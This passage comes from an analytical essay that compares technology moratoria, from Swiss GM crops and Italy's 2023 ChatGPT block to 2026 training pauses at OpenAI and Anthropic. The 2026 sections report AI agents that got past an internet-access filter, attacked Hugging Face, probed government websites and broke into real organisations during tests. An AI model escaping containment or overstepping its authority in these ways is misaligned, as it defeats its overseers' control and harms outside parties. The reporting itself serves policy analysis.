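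These findings did not end the moratorium. Parliament had already extended it to 2013, partly to wait for the results. In December 2012, less than four months after the final report, it extended the moratorium again, to the end of 2017. Later votes moved the end date to 2021, 2025 and 2030, so the moratorium that voters approved for five years is now due to last 25.

A legislator could accept every finding and still vote for an extension, because the programme had also found that the moratorium cost farmers little, and many consumers did not want GM food whether or not it was safe. But the main question the researchers had answered, whether the crops were dangerous, did not decide the vote.

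The Swiss moratorium had the safeguard that critics usually ask for, which is that it expired unless legislators renewed it, and they renewed it five times. That makes it better evidence for Matthew Barnett's worry about indefinite AI pauses than his own example of German nuclear power. Still, the Swiss could eat imported food and lost little by waiting. A pause in AI would affect far more money and perhaps many lives, so companies and patients would press much harder to end it.

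### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, having found no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train ChatGPT. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) reports that ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April.

The regulator set clear conditions for lifting the block. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had until 30 April to explain how it used personal data, give a proper legal basis for training on it, let people correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask users to confirm their age. Some tasks had later deadlines, such as an age-verification system due by 30 September. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI introduced changes and restored the service two days before the April deadline. The block therefore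 ended partly on the basis of promises, and the regulator continued its investigation.

The block was sudden and affected only one of several similar countries, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered.

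A new version, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first version and its result. It covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison and uses four working days before the block and four after. It records whether certain kinds of work appeared for each developer on a given day, then compares the change in Italy with the change in the other countries.

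Kreitmeir and Raschky now find no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of the developers' work. The exception is that Italians became less likely to resolve reported problems, which GitHub calls "closing issues". On an average day, about 1.4% of developers in the sample closed an issue, and the block lowered that share among Italians by about 0.45 percentage points.

Developers with newer accounts did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect shrank over the following days. ChatGPT may have often given wrong answers to programming questions in 2023 that beginners were worse at spotting, or it may have distracted them. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

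*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), which covered a longer period, found nearly the opposite. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced the study's measure of productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When the service returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. ChatGPT had raised productivity most among less experienced developers.

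The longer study is probably the better guide to the effect of a month without ChatGPT, because software projects take weeks and four days may capture little more than the initial disruption. But both studies have the weakness described in the previous section, since they include tens of thousands of people but only one country that lost access. In a placebo test that compares whole countries, one blocked country out of three can't give a p-value below 33%, and one out of four can't give one below 25%. Anything else that happened to Italian developers that month could look like an effect of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky reduce this worry somewhat, because they repeated their analysis for the week before Easter in 2022 and found no similar pattern.

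Financial analysts also seem to have worked less well without the tool. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so news about a company affected both groups. The Italians issued fewer profit forecasts during the block, and forecasts became less accurate.

In an earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed less exposed firms by around 9%. That gap is too large to be the cost of a four-week block on one chatbot. Share prices depend on what investors expect, and some may have feared that the block would last or spread to other countries.

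### Getting round the block

Italians began looking for ways around the block almost at once. The easiest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been, on a scale where the busiest day counts as 100%. The average increase over the week was 21 points. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

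Bolici and colleagues list the 25 searches whose association with ChatGPT grew the most around the time of the block, and 11 of them include the word "VPN", though searches don't show how many people got around the block. They also analysed 15,005 posts on the social network X, found that most opinions of the block were negative, and concluded that bans on disruptive technologies are likely to be ineffective and unpopular. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people who post about ChatGPT on X are more likely than most people to want it back.

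Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers, which means much of the evasion may have happened at home. This is mildly encouraging for a moratorium on self-improving AI, because that work takes place inside large organisations, which have more to lose than individuals do. But these organisations could rent chips abroad almost as easily as an Italian could install a VPN.

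Beyond this, Italy's block provides little evidence about a moratorium on self-improving AI, because Italians lost a finished product while OpenAI could go on developing the next one in California. A moratorium of the kind Amodei's critics want would mostly stop the development of new systems and leave existing products available. The Italian studies measure what users lose when they no longer have a tool, not when a better one arrives late. They contain no evidence on whether a halt improves safety research.

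Even the figures for lost access are out of date. ChatGPT in 2023 answered questions and wrote short pieces of code, and Italian programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. A company that relies on AI agents for most of its code would presumably lose much more than 6% if all of them suddenly became unavailable.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

The pauses at AI companies in 2026 come closer to a moratorium on self-improvement. After discovering that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training that prepared the company's latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned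 reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). The company started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began.

The extra precautions did not solve the containment problem. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, it then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a term it defined broadly. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

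This stop was much wider than the one in August. An AI agent needs tools to run code and carry out experiments, so a strict version would have halted most AI-led research on the models it covered. Less capable models and uses without tools could continue. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That condition is sensible, but OpenAI both set it and judged whether it had been met.

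Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic made a narrower pause over the summer, after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Other training continued, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after it published the post.

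Its delay of the next flagship model is more substantial. In an essay quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

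Anthropic has stopped only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company announced improved versions of two existing models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the delay. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one while testing continues. The delay does not stop Claude from doing research, so it is closer to a ban on large training runs than to a pause in self-improvement.

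Anthropic says it has used the time to set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models, to make their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) harder to steal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude is helping to write.

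The 18,000 figure is less informative than it sounds, because it could include thousands of trivial faults and nobody outside the company can tell how many serious ones remain. It also measures security against intruders, whereas the delay's harder aim is to make the models themselves more trustworthy, for which no similar figure exists. Claude's help with the repairs does support the idea that existing models could speed up some safety work during a wider pause.

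WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, and one day's trading is weak evidence, but the rise counts a little against the claim that shareholders make any voluntary delay impossible.

### Whether rivals slowed down

There is little sign that one company's pause led the others to stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's incident of 20 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In November, while Anthropic's training was on hold, Google released Gemini 4 Neon. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Meta delayed a model that year over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that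 the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Release dates are a poor measure of this. Companies finish most of the training long before a model goes on sale, so a slowdown that began in September might not affect a rival's releases until the following year. Anthropic also kept quiet about its delay until 30 November, so competitors could hardly have responded before then. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. That proposal concerns where development should stop and would not by itself delay OpenAI's next model.

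Public evidence of what the pauses achieved comes almost entirely from the companies. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered the July attack but not the weeks of repair that followed. An outside evaluator could have tested whether each pause made agents harder to lose control of by running the same containment tests before and after it, but no such comparison seems to have appeared.

### Why some pauses end and others don't

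| Moratorium | When it was supposed to end | How long it lasted | Main task during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Once scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them | 7 months | Designing containment |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | After 60 days | Just over a year | Public discussion |
| Funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Once the government had a new policy | 3 years 2 months | Assessing risks and benefits |
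| GM crops in Switzerland, 2005 | After five years | Due to reach 25 years | Research on harms and benefits |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Once OpenAI met listed privacy demands | 4 weeks | Changes to the service |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Once Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

A fixed date was the least reliable way to end a pause. Both moratoria that had an end date overran it, because the people who set the date could also change it. The pauses in Italy and at Asilomar ended quickly because they depended on completing a specific task, such as publishing a privacy notice or agreeing on containment rules.

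But a task that people can finish may not make the technology safe. OpenAI met Italy's demands in a month without having to show that ChatGPT was safe, and the Sanders and Casar pause could end in much the same way. A pause that ended only once self-improving AI was safe would set the right task, but without an accepted test for safety, it might last as long as Switzerland's. Scientists at Asilomar reached a compromise by agreeing on containment strict enough for each kind of experiment, without having to prove that recombinant DNA was harmless.

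Research during a pause affected the outcome only when someone had agreed to act on it. The organisers at Asilomar needed rules before the work could resume, so they wrote them. The Swiss programme was larger and more thorough, but the law did not require any particular response from parliament if the researchers found no harm.

Narrow rules were easier to follow, but exceptions and workarounds soon appeared. NIH exempted almost half the projects that the virus pause had stopped, and Genentech avoided strict containment by making the same gene in a different way. Self-improving AI is harder to define than either kind of experiment, so a moratorium on it would probably need a standing body to decide difficult cases and publish its reasons.

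Six cases, chosen partly because they are well known, can't establish how moratoria usually turn out. None shows that a pause prevented a disaster, since nobody knows what would have happened without the pause.

The 1974 moratorium was also easier to organise because the biologists belonged to a small field and most of the Americans among them depended on public money. Frontier AI has few developers too, which makes a moratorium easier to organise than one might expect from the number of AI users. But those developers can raise money from investors, as Anthropic did when it sold $81 billion of shares in November, so a government could not stop them by withdrawing its funding. It would have to pass a law or persuade them to agree.
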